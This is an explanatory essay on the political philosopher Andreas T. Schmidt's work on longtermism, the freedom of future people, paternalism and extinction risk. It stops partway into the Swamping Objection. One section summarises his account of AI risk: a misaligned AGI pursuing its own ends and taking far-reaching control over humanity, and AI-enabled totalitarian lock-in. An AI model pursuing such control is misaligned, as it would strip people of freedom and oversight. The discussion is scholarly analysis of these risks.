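# Andreas T. Schmidt on existential risk and institutions for future generations

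## Who is Andreas T. Schmidt, and where has he spoken about the long-term future?

Andreas T. Schmidt is a political philosopher at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He has lectured and written about longtermism since at least 2020. Longtermism is the view that improving humanity's long-term future is a key moral priority, where "long-term" can mean thousands or millions of years. Schmidt mainly asks what this view would mean for laws, public policies and political systems, whereas most discussions of it concern individuals, such as philanthropists deciding where to give.

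Schmidt is Professor of Moral and Political Philosophy at the University of Groningen. His staff page, *A.T. (Andreas) Schmidt, Prof*, lists his fields as political theory, ethics, public health ethics and the philosophy of public policy. According to SCOOP's *Dr. A. T. (Andreas) Schmidt*, an older profile from his time as associate professor, he earned a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford and held a research post in values and public policy at Princeton before moving to Groningen, where he directed the master's programme in Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE) and sat on the board of the PPE Centre.

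Much of his earlier work is about freedom. In a 2016 article, "Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom", he asked which obstacles make people unfree and which merely leave them unable to do something. Going by the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, his answer is roughly that an obstacle makes a person unfree if and only if somebody else is morally responsible for it and it blocks something the person could do if abilities were distributed in the best way available. Nobody is responsible for the fact that humans can't breathe underwater, for example, so that inability makes no one unfree. In a 2017 article he complained that theorists mostly look at a person's freedom at one moment and neglect freedom across a lifetime. Some years later he took up the related subject of freedom across many lifetimes.

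He has also defended nudging, which means steering people's decisions by changing how options are presented, and has argued that concern for freedom does not rule out even a ban on cigarettes. Several of his papers defend consequentialism, which judges acts or institutions by how good their consequences are. Some egalitarians hold that an equal distribution is better in itself than an unequal one. In a 2024 article, Schmidt argues that this view gives counterintuitive results when applied across generations, and that attempts to exclude comparisons between generations don't work.

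### Longtermism and its versions

In the chapter *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), Schmidt and the philosopher Jacob Barrett set out the standard case for longtermism in three steps. First, people in the distant future matter morally, and their wellbeing doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Second, there might be vast numbers of them. Third, people alive now can sometimes predictably affect how well the distant future goes, most obviously by preventing human extinction.

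For the second step, Schmidt and Barrett use estimates from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is about 10<sup>14</sup>, or roughly 10,000 for every person alive today. If space settlement or digital minds have even a small probability, the estimates range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>. Schmidt and Barrett advise readers to take these figures with "a heavy grain of salt" and claim only that the expected number is probably orders of magnitude greater than the number of people alive today.

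Longtermists disagree about how much weight the long-term future should carry. Strong longtermists hold that positively affecting it is the key moral priority and typically outweighs concern for the near term, while weak longtermists hold that it is one key priority among others. If a government had to choose between shortening hospital waiting lists and lowering the risk of engineered pandemics over the coming centuries, a strong longtermist would usually favour lowering the pandemic risk. A weak longtermist could still choose the hospitals, while thinking that pandemic risk deserves far more attention than governments now give it.

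They also differ on how far ahead to look. Medium longtermism considers the next several hundred to several thousand years, while full longtermism considers humanity's whole future, millions or billions of years. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that the full version needs more assumptions. One is that a future with more happy lives is better, which some theories of population ethics deny. Another is the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous century or so, after which the yearly risk of extinction will fall to a very low level.

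The second assumption matters because, if the risk of extinction stays at one in ten per century forever, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one more. That would still do a great deal of good, but far less than securing billions of years. Surviving this century gives humanity a realistic chance of the enormous future that full longtermists have in mind only if later risk drops very low. Medium longtermism doesn't need that drop. People living over the next few thousand years would probably still outnumber those alive today many times over, so the stakes remain high.

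Institutional longtermism, a view that matters for Schmidt in particular, holds that in judging which institutions are morally worth choosing, "we should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects." "Expected" means what one should expect given the evidence. "Significant weight" leaves open whether the view is weak or strong, and "often" allows that in many contexts the long term won't change the verdict.

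### Existential risk, extinction risk and trajectory change

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Schmidt and Barrett quote the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk as a "risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction, but also a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an advanced AI that permanently disempowers humanity. Trajectory change means making the future better or worse, assuming humanity survives. For example, less severe climate change would improve the future, while a lasting worldwide dictatorship would make it worse.

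These categories overlap. The lasting dictatorship is a trajectory change, since people survive it, but if it never ends it also looks like the destruction of humanity's potential, which would make it an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Schmidt and Barrett call the boundary fuzzy and avoid the term "existential risk" for that reason. Writing alone in *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), Schmidt makes a similar division between actions that make humanity's path more valuable and actions that prolong humanity's future, mainly by lowering extinction risk. He puts a nuclear winter that leaves a small, struggling population for a very long time in the first category. His remarks on extinction therefore leave out a good part of what others would call existential risk.

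### The record, from 2020 to 2025

On 4 March 2020, Schmidt and Simon Friederich, a colleague at University College Groningen, gave the opening talk of the Groningen Longtermism Lecture Series, "The Next One Billion Years". The PPE Centre organised the series with Effective Altruism Groningen, a local group of the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources at hand. The Centre and the group had also co-hosted a lecture by Hilary Greaves on the moral importance of the long-term future in March 2019, according to SCOOP's *2 lecture events at the Centre for PPE with Hilary Greaves (Oxford)* (2019).

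According to the University of Groningen's announcement, *Longtermism and Existential Risk* (2020), Schmidt was to discuss the ethics of future generations and longtermism as "one radical approach" to it. Friederich was to explain why a focus on humanity's future directs attention to threats to its survival. The two would then briefly survey some of those threats, including catastrophic climate change, AI takeover and pandemics.

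The organisers describe longtermism in strong terms, as the view that "we often have overriding duties" to attend to future people's wellbeing because they may vastly outnumber the living. They announced before the talk that Schmidt would discuss this view, which he could do without holding it. Their announcement is therefore good evidence of his topic and the date, but hardly any evidence of his opinion.

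His first longtermist publication, "Economic inequality and the long-term future", written with Daan Juijn, came soon after and drew on his existing interest in equality. (Schmidt and Barrett cite it as 2021; the journal issue is from 2023.) The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that longtermists can mostly ignore economic inequality, because sustainable growth compounds and matters far more. Schmidt and Juijn reply that reducing inequality within a generation is probably valuable whether one takes a short, medium or long view. They argue that more equal societies are likely to emit less greenhouse gas, face a lower risk of elites capturing political institutions, and be better able to provide public goods and handle long-term risks.

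Schmidt described his first reaction to longtermism in *Why we should care about people who don't exist yet*, a profile in the university newspaper UKrant from 29 March 2022. He told Boomsma (2022) that the idea had struck him as "a little far off" and "a little weird". "Emotionally, I found it difficult", he said, to see why anyone should worry about such distant people when there were so many problems in the present.

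He then changed his mind, and Boomsma gives two reasons. He realised that looking after future people seldom conflicts with looking after one's own children or grandchildren, and he finds it exciting to follow philosophical arguments where they lead, since they "sometimes take you to surprising places". The first reason suggests that accepting longtermism would require less sacrifice than it seemed to, and the second describes his temperament, but neither is an argument that longtermism is true. The profile's argument for the view is the familiar one that far more people will live in the future than live now, which Boomsma presents as what longtermists say. She doesn't say when Schmidt changed his mind, so it is unclear whether he had done so by the time he gave the 2020 talk.

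Boomsma also describes Schmidt, in her own words, as an effective altruist, which fits with his speaking in a series that the local effective altruism group helped to run. While explaining what longtermists believe, Schmidt says in the article that "you should care about humans" who will live in a thousand or even a hundred million years. UKrant's editors turned this into a display line, "We should care about humans that live 100 million years from now", which reads as his own demand. He may well agree with it. But the profile's quotations are good evidence of what he thinks, its paraphrases are somewhat weaker evidence, and its headlines and display lines are weaker still.

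By then he was, in Boomsma's words, "slowly redirecting his research", and the chapter with Barrett was part of this. A first version appeared in September 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2025 in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Barrett and Schmidt made their claims more cautious between the working paper and a later manuscript. In the abstract of *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) wrote that the standard case for longtermism "is more robust" for institutions than for individual action, but in the later manuscript they wrote that it "may be more robust". The early abstract also defined institutional longtermism as making the long-term future "a key moral priority" in building or shaping institutions, while the later definition requires only giving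 it significant weight.

The chapter is a research agenda, according to its subtitle, and its two authors ask readers to treat the discussion as ideas that merit further work, not as finished arguments. Schmidt was willing to put his name to the chapter, but readers can't tell from the text which sentences are his.

Schmidt and Barrett write that they are "mostly concerned" with weak longtermism, but they also present an argument for the strong version, which they adapt from Greaves and MacAskill and call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument. According to this argument, when enough value is at stake, considerations such as justice and legitimacy largely give way to producing the best outcome, much as they seem to in a war or a natural disaster. Choices between institutions that significantly affect the long-term future put an enormous amount of value at stake, so on this view they should be based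 largely on which option has the best expected outcome. Schmidt and Barrett call the argument simple and powerful but note that many people find it hard to accept. For instance, someone who thinks that large numbers of small harms can never outweigh one great harm can deny that a huge future population means huge stakes. Schmidt and Barrett set such objections aside and spend the rest of the chapter asking whether political values defeat longtermism, "or at least its strong version", or perhaps support it, and they leave the question open.

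*The Freedom of Future People* is a better guide to Schmidt's own position, because he wrote it alone and argues for a thesis in it. The thesis, which he calls long-term liberalism, is that freedom should be a central political goal and that its distribution in the long-term future should often be a particular concern. He is again modest about longtermism. He writes that his arguments are meant to work with either weak or strong longtermism, over either a medium or a full horizon. He implicitly assumes the weak form but doesn't choose between the horizons. He also admits that he gives only the "initial case" for long-term liberalism and leaves some objections unanswered. Neither this paper nor the chapter supports the claim that he thinks the far future outweighs everything else.

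The Global Priorities Institute issued that paper in September 2023, with a note from Schmidt inviting comments. *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, a leading journal in the field, published it in 2025, in volume 53. The opening of the journal abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, matches the working paper word for word, so Schmidt evidently kept the thesis and the first of his three arguments. But the details may well have changed elsewhere in the eighteen-page article, so it is safest to attribute quotations from the 2023 text to the working paper.

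In January 2025 Schmidt taught a session called "Longtermism and our duty towards far-future people" at an online winter school in Groningen, where Friederich was again a speaker. The programme, in PhilEvents' *Climate Change and the Long-Term Future* (2025), raises the question of whether duties to all future people would "trump any short-term concerns", which is roughly the question that divides strong longtermists from weak ones. In November 2025 he presented the chapter with Barrett in an online seminar that researchers in Dublin and Seville ran, according to PhilEvents' *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2025).

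Schmidt also has a newer project, "The Case for Institutional Longtermism". He spoke under that title at a Hamburg workshop on 9 May 2025, according to the programme in the University of Hamburg's *Vulnerability and Intergenerational Justice* (2025). He also took a paper of the same name to a reading group in Lisbon. The undated notice for the reading group, IFILNOVA's *Andreas Schmidt on “The Case for Institutional Longtermism”*, describes the paper as work in progress. The title suggests that he now wants to argue for the view that he and Barrett had only sketched, but it doesn't show whether he has moved beyond the weak version.

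## How do his views on freedom and paternalism lead him to care about future people?

Philosophers who write about freedom and future generations have often seen a conflict between the two. Protecting the climate, for instance, may mean limiting gas-guzzling cars and cheap meat, and liberals seem committed to opposing such limits. Several authors have concluded that liberalism conflicts too much with our duties to future people and have turned to other theories. Schmidt replies that they overlook the freedom of future people. He points to a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the government's climate legislation because it left too much of the emissions reduction to later years and so failed to protect freedom over time.

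In UKrant's *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, Schmidt had still treated this as an open question, saying that values such as freedom and equality "are specified for existing people". Long-term liberalism is his answer for freedom, and it depends a good deal on how he understands freedom.

### What he means by freedom

Schmidt understands freedom as option-freedom, which concerns the options that are open or closed to a person. He defends what he calls the Ability View, on which a person is free to do something if and only if that person is able to do it. Some other theorists say that a person is free to do something as long as nobody else stands in the way. On their view, a man bedridden with an illness that nobody caused is free to travel, since nobody is stopping him, whereas on Schmidt's view he is not free to travel because he is unable to.

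This fits his 2016 account of unfreedom, in which a person is unfree only if somebody else is responsible for the obstacle. Together, the two definitions allow a person to be neither free nor unfree to do something. The bedridden man isn't free to travel, but he isn't unfree to travel either, unless, say, his government could easily have supplied a cure and chose not to.

On the Ability View, a drought or a pandemic makes future people less free even if nobody interferes with them, and a new vaccine makes them freer. Schmidt thinks most of his arguments would also work on the rival account, with suitable adjustments.

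Besides particular freedoms, there is overall freedom, which comes in degrees. The simplest way to measure it is to count options, but the total depends on what counts as one option. A choice between two wine cellars gives you more freedom than a choice between two bottles, though you choose between two things in each case. Most theorists also think that the quality of options matters. Schmidt assumes that a workable measure exists, though he doesn't offer one here, and that, other things equal, more options and better options both make a person freer.

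Schmidt distinguishes between freedom's telic and deontic value. Freedom has telic value insofar as it does some good, for example by improving people's wellbeing or helping societies progress, and the right response to this value is to promote freedom. It has deontic value insofar as people are agents who set their own ends, and the right response to that is to respect their choices. The two can conflict. Suppose a woman is about to put her savings into a restaurant that will almost certainly fail. Stopping her would probably leave her with more options in ten years, which is a telic reason to stop her. But it's her money and her plan, so someone who takes deontic value seriously will say that we should still leave her alone.

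In a footnote, Schmidt says he is inclined to think that telic value, properly spelled out, captures what is plausible about deontic value. He doesn't argue for this, and then works out what follows from each kind of value. But the remark matters for what he says about paternalism.

### How he ranks distributions of freedom

A government's choices will usually make some people freer and others less free, so Schmidt needs a way to compare the results. For telic value, he assumes prioritarianism. This means adding up everyone's overall freedom, where an extra unit always counts for something but counts for less the more freedom its recipient already has.

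He gives no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the value of each person's freedom is the square root of its amount. Raising Ana from 1 unit to 4 takes her root from 1 to 2. Raising Ben from 81 units to 100 takes his root from 9 to 10. Each change improves the outcome by 1, although Ben gains 19 units and Ana only 3. Redistribution can also improve the outcome. If Ben, at 81, loses 5 units to somebody who has 4, his root drops from 9 to about 8.7 while the other person's rises from 2 to 3.

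Schmidt prefers this to an unweighted total because he thinks extra freedom probably does more good for people who have little of it. He also prefers it to requiring the greatest equal freedom for all, since some inequality seems acceptable if it is needed for far more freedom overall, and a strict concern with equality can favour "levelling down", or taking freedom from some people when nobody else gains any. Another advantage is that what a person's freedom adds to the total depends only on how much that person has, so nobody has to decide whether it is bad in itself that medieval peasants had fewer options than we do. He objects to that kind of comparison between generations in his work on equality.

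For deontic value, Schmidt uses a different standard, partly borrowed from the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti. Under this standard, everyone, including future people, should have sufficient freedom, and we should not severely and unjustifiably reduce anyone's freedom, even if that person would still have enough. Schmidt also assumes that telic value gives us some reason to create very free people, while respect gives us none, though respect does give us reason not to create people who would have very little freedom.

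He calls these assumptions "somewhat plausible" and says he makes them mainly to get on with the argument. Someone who rejects prioritarianism can therefore still accept most of what follows.

### Why liberals should care about future freedom

Long-term liberalism starts from the reasons liberals already give for valuing freedom. Schmidt relies on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea that freedom has non-specific value. We want money, for example, both for the things we already plan to buy and for whatever we may turn out to want later. Freedom can be useful in the same open-ended way, so it can matter a great deal even if it has no value in itself.

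Schmidt gives several reasons for thinking that it does. People's tastes and values change over their lives, and psychologists have found that people underestimate how much, so they have reason to keep options open for their later selves. It also makes sense to look around before settling on a career or a partner. People learn from what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". They also need options to develop a sense of control over their lives and to express who they are.

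Other reasons apply to whole societies. People want different things, and a free society lets more of them get what they want. People can also learn from one another's experiments, including the failed ones. Since we disagree about what a good life is, and any of us might be wrong, we have some reason not to force one conception on everybody.

None of this depends on when a person lives. People born in 2300 will presumably also change their minds, explore and disagree, so Schmidt concludes that, absent a counterargument, liberals should value their freedom for the same reasons. He thinks some of these reasons get stronger over time. If we learn something from a costly social experiment, more people benefit from the lesson the longer the future lasts. And societies have changed so quickly over the last two centuries that later generations will probably want lives quite unlike ours, which makes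 it riskier to choose for them.

I find it hard to see how a liberal could resist this step, except perhaps by denying that people in the very distant future will resemble us in these ways.

That denial would be strange when applied to people a few centuries away. The step is also modest, because it gives future freedom some weight but not the particular weight that long-term liberalism calls for. Schmidt defends that particular weight mainly with the Scale Argument, which appeals to how many future people there may be, and secondarily by appealing to how free they might become.

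### Could future people be much freer than we are?

The secondary reason is the Level Argument. If things go well, future people might have far more freedom than anybody has today, so we have some reason to steer towards that future and to help humanity last long enough to reach it. Schmidt doesn't predict this, and says that average freedom might also stagnate or collapse.

He gives three reasons to think that large increases in freedom are possible. Industrialisation has greatly expanded what people can do, which gives us some reason to doubt that freedom has already peaked. Technology could free people from work they would rather not do, and medicine could give them longer and healthier lives. Social norms could also loosen further, since societies have only recently made much progress in reducing restrictions based on gender.

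The argument would fail if extra freedom were worth little beyond roughly the level that well-off people in rich countries already have. Schmidt considers this possibility in "Do we have too much choice?", which PhilPeople lists as a 2025 article in *Economics and Philosophy*. He argues against the Sufficiency View, which holds that expanding choice is important only up to a level not far above what such people have now. The psychologist Barry Schwartz goes further, arguing that an abundance of choice makes people miserable because they agonise over decisions and then regret them.

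Schmidt answers that the evidence for "choice overload" is too weak. One review of fifty studies found an average effect of almost zero, with more choice helping in some experiments and hurting in others. Most of the research also concerns shopping and measures how people feel shortly afterwards. Spending an afternoon choosing jeans may be tiresome, but you can then buy the same pair for years, and a difficult choice between careers can benefit you for even longer.

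He also asks how the Sufficiency View would have looked in the past. In 1982, a typical northern European had a shorter life expectancy and a much lower income than today, and faced narrower expectations about gender and sexuality. People at the time might have called that level of choice sufficient, but few would now. There is still room for improvement today. In one study that Schmidt cites, researchers asked people at random moments whether they would like to skip to the end of what they were doing, and people wanted to skip about 40% of their day.

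This is a good argument against putting the limit near present levels. It gives less support to the idea that freedom stays valuable at the levels people might reach in a thousand years, and Schmidt allows that further options might add nothing above some very high level. His ranking also somewhat weakens the Level Argument. With the earlier square-root weights, raising a future person from 400 units to 441 counts the same as raising Ana from 1 to 4. Schmidt acknowledges the general point and says his weights might favour the global poor over future people who would already be very free.

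The argument also seems to depend on the Ability View more than his other arguments do, although he doesn't say so. A cure for dementia would greatly expand what people can do, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone freer if freedom were only the absence of interference by others.

### Why longtermists should be liberals

In the second step, Schmidt argues that people who already want to improve the long-term future should care about freedom in particular, because they are very uncertain about both what their actions will lead to and what is morally good. He proposes three rules of thumb for acting under such uncertainty, and argues that promoting freedom usually does well on all of them.

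One approach is to prefer robust actions, which turn out well across many possible futures and many reasonable moral views. Freedom has some merit on nearly all credible views. A fundamentalist theocracy would be terrible on most of them, though Schmidt grants that it has some tiny chance of being the best political system.

Another is to keep options open and avoid what can't be undone. Later generations will know more than we do, especially about their own circumstances, and may have made some moral progress. If we fix our contested values in place and they turn out to be mistaken, later generations will be stuck with them.

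The last is to empower future people, for example by passing on knowledge, wealth and working public institutions. Schmidt argues that free societies are better at this because they allow more experiments and more open discussion. He adds the condition that future people really are in a better position to choose wisely. This matters because greater capabilities also give people more ways to do irreversible damage, in which case empowering them would conflict with keeping options open.

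Schmidt claims only that freedom typically helps in these ways, other things being equal. Moral uncertainty can also favour a restriction. For instance, factory farming would be very bad if animals matter a great deal, and he suggests that this risk might outweigh any moral case for allowing it.

### Is he an anti-paternalist?

Besides having these practical advantages, Schmidt says, long-term liberalism partly captures a duty not to treat future generations paternalistically, which the philosopher Andreas Bengtson defends. Preserving their freedom limits how far we can run their lives for their own good. Schmidt's other work, however, doesn't suggest that he opposes paternalism in general.

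Schmidt has spent years defending nudges, which leave the options themselves unchanged, as he and Engelen point out in *The ethics of nudging*. In *The power to nudge* (2018), a short LSE piece for general readers, he uses the example of organ donation in the Netherlands, where the upper house had just voted 38 to 36 to register citizens as donors unless they opt out. That policy mainly helps other people, so it is hardly paternalistic. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out comes closer to paternalism, since it is meant to benefit the employees.

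Some critics worry about the power that nudging gives governments over citizens, even if governments use it well. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) replies that governments can avoid this "alien control" if their nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Others object that nudges exploit quirks of psychology and so treat people as irrational. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Schmidt answers with an "ecological" model of rationality. Roughly, this model counts a way of deciding as rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, so going along with a sensible default can be rational.

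His position on banning cigarettes goes well beyond nudging. Taking away an option often interferes with freedom more than never offering it, but he thinks the fact that people can already buy cigarettes is at best a very weak reason to keep them on sale.

Schmidt thinks a ban can be compatible with freedom because he considers people's freedom over their whole lives. The option to smoke adds something to a person's freedom today. But many smokers become addicted, and tobacco kills up to half of them, taking away every option they would have had in the years they lose. Under some conditions, then, removing the option to smoke can leave people with more freedom over their lifetimes.

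The same concern with how an interference affects people's options over time can explain why he wants limits on paternalism towards future people. A cigarette ban removes one option whose effects we understand well and may preserve many others, whereas a constitution that permanently imposed our idea of a good life would remove many options from people whose wants we can barely guess. On this reading, his positions are consistent, but "anti-paternalist" is the wrong name for them, because he cares about how much freedom people end up with. Schmidt doesn't connect tobacco with future generations himself, but he does say, in arguing for future freedom, that liberals should look beyond a person's freedom at a single moment.

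The fit between Schmidt's view of freedom and a smoking ban depends on his inclination to explain freedom's deontic value (the value of respecting it) in terms of its telic value (the value of people having it). He describes respecting people's freedom as not interfering with them, even when interference would give them more options. A smoker could object to a ban on those grounds. If deontic value is separate from telic value, Schmidt needs a further reply to the smoker.

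His view also differs from Bengtson's more than their overlap suggests. In *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, Bengtson (2019) argues that we can act paternalistically towards future people only if our act doesn't prevent them from coming into existence, they are able to make the choice themselves without significant disadvantage, and we are not very uncertain about their preferences. Bengtson's main example is a constitutional policy adopted because we don't trust later generations to choose wisely.

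The last condition is hard to meet for people living thousands of years from now, because we know so little about what they will want. So on Bengtson's account, much of what we do to them won't count as paternalism, and a duty against paternalism would protect them less the further in the future they live. Schmidt treats the same ignorance as a reason to leave them more freedom. This comparison is an inference from the two positions, but if it is right, long-term liberalism protects people in the distant future better than a duty against paternalism could.

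Schmidt defends nudging partly by arguing that citizens can control it democratically. Future people can't vote on the laws, defaults and institutions we hand down to them, so that defence doesn't apply when we shape their choices. Schmidt doesn't raise this further difficulty.

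## What does he say about existential risk, including risk from AI?

Schmidt hardly uses the term "existential risk". He and Barrett avoid it in their chapter because they find it too fuzzy, and in his 2023 paper he uses it mostly to report another researcher's estimate. He writes instead about extinction, catastrophes, and better and worse paths for humanity if it survives. The distinction matters because some of his reasons for preventing a lasting dictatorship don't apply to preventing extinction, and vice versa.

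### The threats he names

In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, he told UKrant that he was worried about nuclear war and global pandemics, including engineered ones. The article also lists climate change and AI. According to the article, he thinks people who give it some thought are easily convinced that the most important thing anyone can do for distant people may be to make sure they get to live at all.

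Schmidt lists more risks in his 2023 paper, including supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in attributing most extinction risk to human activity: misaligned AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and technologies not yet developed. He also discusses what Ord calls risk factors, which make extinction more likely without causing it. For example, a war between great powers might not kill everyone, but it could raise the risk of destructive AI, bioweapons or an accidental nuclear launch. Schmidt thinks the capture of democratic institutions and the rise of fascist movements are also risk factors, since badly governed societies are probably worse at preventing catastrophes and coping with them.

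Climate change could contribute to extinction, but it could also make a surviving humanity poorer for a very long time. Schmidt and Barrett note that 20 to 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today can remain in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Continually adapting to floods and droughts would take resources away from other uses.

The remedies Schmidt lists are climate mitigation, nuclear arms control or disarmament, pandemic prevention, technical AI safety and AI governance. He leaves the details to others. He thinks that where nobody yet knows what would help, research to find out often has great expected value.

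### What he says about AI

The 2022 UKrant interview covers AI briefly, mostly in the journalist's words. Schmidt is quoted only as saying that topics like this are "the more surprising issues you should focus on" if you care about the long term, and that you could potentially make a very big difference.

His own account is in the 2023 paper, where Schmidt writes that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) "comes with grave risks". He distinguishes three problems:

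- The alignment problem is that a powerful AGI might pursue ends that differ from those humans have or should have.
- The control problem is that such an AGI might exercise far-reaching control over humanity. (AI researchers more often use this phrase for the problem of how people can keep control of the AI.)
- The entrenchment problem is that an authoritarian country might use AI to entrench its power and values.

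Entrenchment could happen even with an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants. Whether such an AI counts as misaligned depends on the words "or should have", since it would serve goals that some humans have but arguably shouldn't.

Schmidt expects that takeover or entrenchment would leave future people with little freedom, and points out that a misaligned AGI might not care much about human freedom. He gives the most detail on totalitarian lock-in, in which authoritarian power becomes fixed for a very long time. Dictatorships have so far tended to weaken when the dictator dies or a rival state defeats them. A superintelligent AI might let a leader extend their power far beyond the country's borders and even beyond their own lifetime.

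Schmidt and Barrett add that AI surveillance and life extension could help dictators cement their rule, and that an all-powerful AGI might lock in whatever goals it had at the start. If so, they write, it is crucial to have good institutions and values when that happens. They also leave open the difficult question of how to reconcile AI safety, which probably requires international action, with the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that centralising political power worldwide would make global totalitarianism more likely. A treaty body strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project might also attract people who want to seize control of it.

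Schmidt is hopeful about AI as well. He thinks that if people develop and use it well, it might "vastly increase our freedom" by expanding what individuals and societies can do. He therefore sees a wide range of possible outcomes, from very low to very high freedom, and doesn't say which are more likely.

Schmidt gives no probability for any of these disasters. He cites Ord's estimate that total existential risk this century is roughly 1 in 6, and presents it as one researcher's figure. That estimate covers all sources of risk and includes catastrophes that people would survive, so it is not an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

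Schmidt made these remarks in 2022 and 2023, and the sources consulted contain no later comments from him on AI safety or AI governance. The recent philosophy articles listed on his University of Groningen research profile, *Andreas Schmidt*, are about consequentialism, blame, choice and the freedom of future people.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), other writers argue for adapting existing liberal tools to manage the far future, a view similar in spirit to Schmidt's. They also discuss the danger that AI development could gradually disempower humanity, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described in 2025. Schmidt's 2023 account doesn't include this gradual version of the risk, but someone who understands freedom as what people are able to do has an obvious reason to worry about it.

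### The Scale Argument

Schmidt's main reason for giving such threats special attention is the Scale Argument. If a policy has significant expected effects on freedom in the long-term future, those effects will typically be vast, because so many people may live then.

He doesn't work through an example, but the population estimates he cites make it easy to construct one. One of them is Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people. If a government programme lowered the risk of extinction in the near future by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, it would save 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, expected lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. The programme would almost certainly make no difference, and its enormous expected value comes from the small chance that it does.

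Schmidt and Barrett warn readers not to put much trust in such estimates and say that exact numbers are "neither possible nor necessary". They acknowledge that some people object to any reliance on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. Suppose you can either save a hundred lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. Standard expected value theory recommends the gamble because it saves a thousand lives in expectation, but many people find that fanatical.

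Schmidt and Barrett reply that institutions can often avoid this problem. A person who donates to an AI safety organisation may have only a tiny chance of making a difference, but a large state has a much better chance. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether any particular policy would achieve even the one chance in 10,000. Schmidt claims only that we can plausibly do something about these risks and that liberals should, at the very least, want us to try harder to find out.

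### Where the case for preventing extinction weakens

The Scale Argument applies most directly to freedom's telic value, which gives us reason to promote freedom. Schmidt admits that freedom's deontic value, which gives us reason to respect people's choices, supports preventing extinction much less strongly. Respect, as he understands it, gives us no reason to create free people, and if humanity died out suddenly, there would be no future people we had failed to respect. Respect would still count against extinction if people had too little freedom for a period beforehand.

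Killing everyone would wrong the people alive at the time. But as Schmidt and Barrett point out when discussing the similar case of justice, this wrong doesn't explain why extinction would be much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but that humanity recovers from.

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, the political philosopher Giacomo Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have moral status now as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. On his view, if we choose trivial benefits over climate action, we wrong them today, even if a later generation fixes the problem before it hurts them. But he thinks our duties to them are weaker than our duties to one another. He argues that expected personhood matters only because actual personhood does, and infers that actual personhood is more valuable. So if we must choose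 between sparing future people the worst of climate change and feeding people who are starving now, and the interests are equally weighty, he thinks we should feed the starving.

Floris's account supports weak longtermism and rules out the strong version. It would help Schmidt explain why respect forbids leaving future people a ruined climate or a dictatorship. It doesn't help much with extinction, since Floris doesn't argue that we must bring expected persons into existence. Awkwardly, it may even imply that if extinction becomes likely enough, future people lose the status that gave them claims on us, because they are no longer sufficiently likely to exist.

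Even for telic value, the case depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. If adding happy or free people doesn't make the world better, the 10<sup>14</sup> lives give us little reason to prevent extinction. Schmidt gets his result most easily from totalism, which adds up the freedom of everyone who ever lives. Views based on average freedom, or on the highest levels anyone reaches, support preventing extinction only if future people would be much freer than we are, and in his Level Argument Schmidt argues that they might be.

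Schmidt doesn't try to solve population ethics, which he says is beyond his scope "(and, frankly, abilities)". He suggests that people who are unsure might use a total with a neutral range. A new life below the range makes the outcome worse, a life within it makes no difference, and a life above it makes the outcome better. Preventing extinction would then be very valuable if future people turned out very free, but would have little value if they ended up in the neutral range.

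Preventing totalitarian lock-in avoids most of these difficulties. If people in 2500 live freely instead of under a dictatorship, that can count as an improvement on total views, average views and views that compare types of future people. Schmidt's case for trajectory change is therefore stronger than his case for preventing extinction.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk can also be less valuable if the risk stays high in later centuries. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of ending humanity. If that risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century is worth only about five-ninths of the value of one century.

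If ten billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 1 in 6 per century (a figure borrowed from Ord), lowering this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points adds about six million expected lives, rather than the ten billion in the earlier example. Six million lives are still a great deal, but the larger figure depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Ord accepts and Thorstad thinks is poorly supported. Schmidt can avoid relying on that hypothesis by adopting medium longtermism, but he then can't use the largest population figures, because its time horizon is shorter.

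Extinction might not deserve priority over smaller catastrophes either. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who summarise their work in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), point out that the usual argument for putting extinction first depends on the assumption that the population would at least partly recover from a lesser disaster. If a pandemic killed 10% of people and the population stayed 10% smaller forever, it would also prevent 10% of all future lives. The population models they examine don't guarantee a recovery. This barely affects Schmidt's view, because he already treats catastrophes that humanity survives as a priority.

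### Would future freedom swamp ours?

The Scale Argument faces what Schmidt calls the Swamping Objection. If the argument works, then with perhaps trillions of future lives at stake, liberalism might endorse severe interference with living people for the sake of "a long and glorious future".

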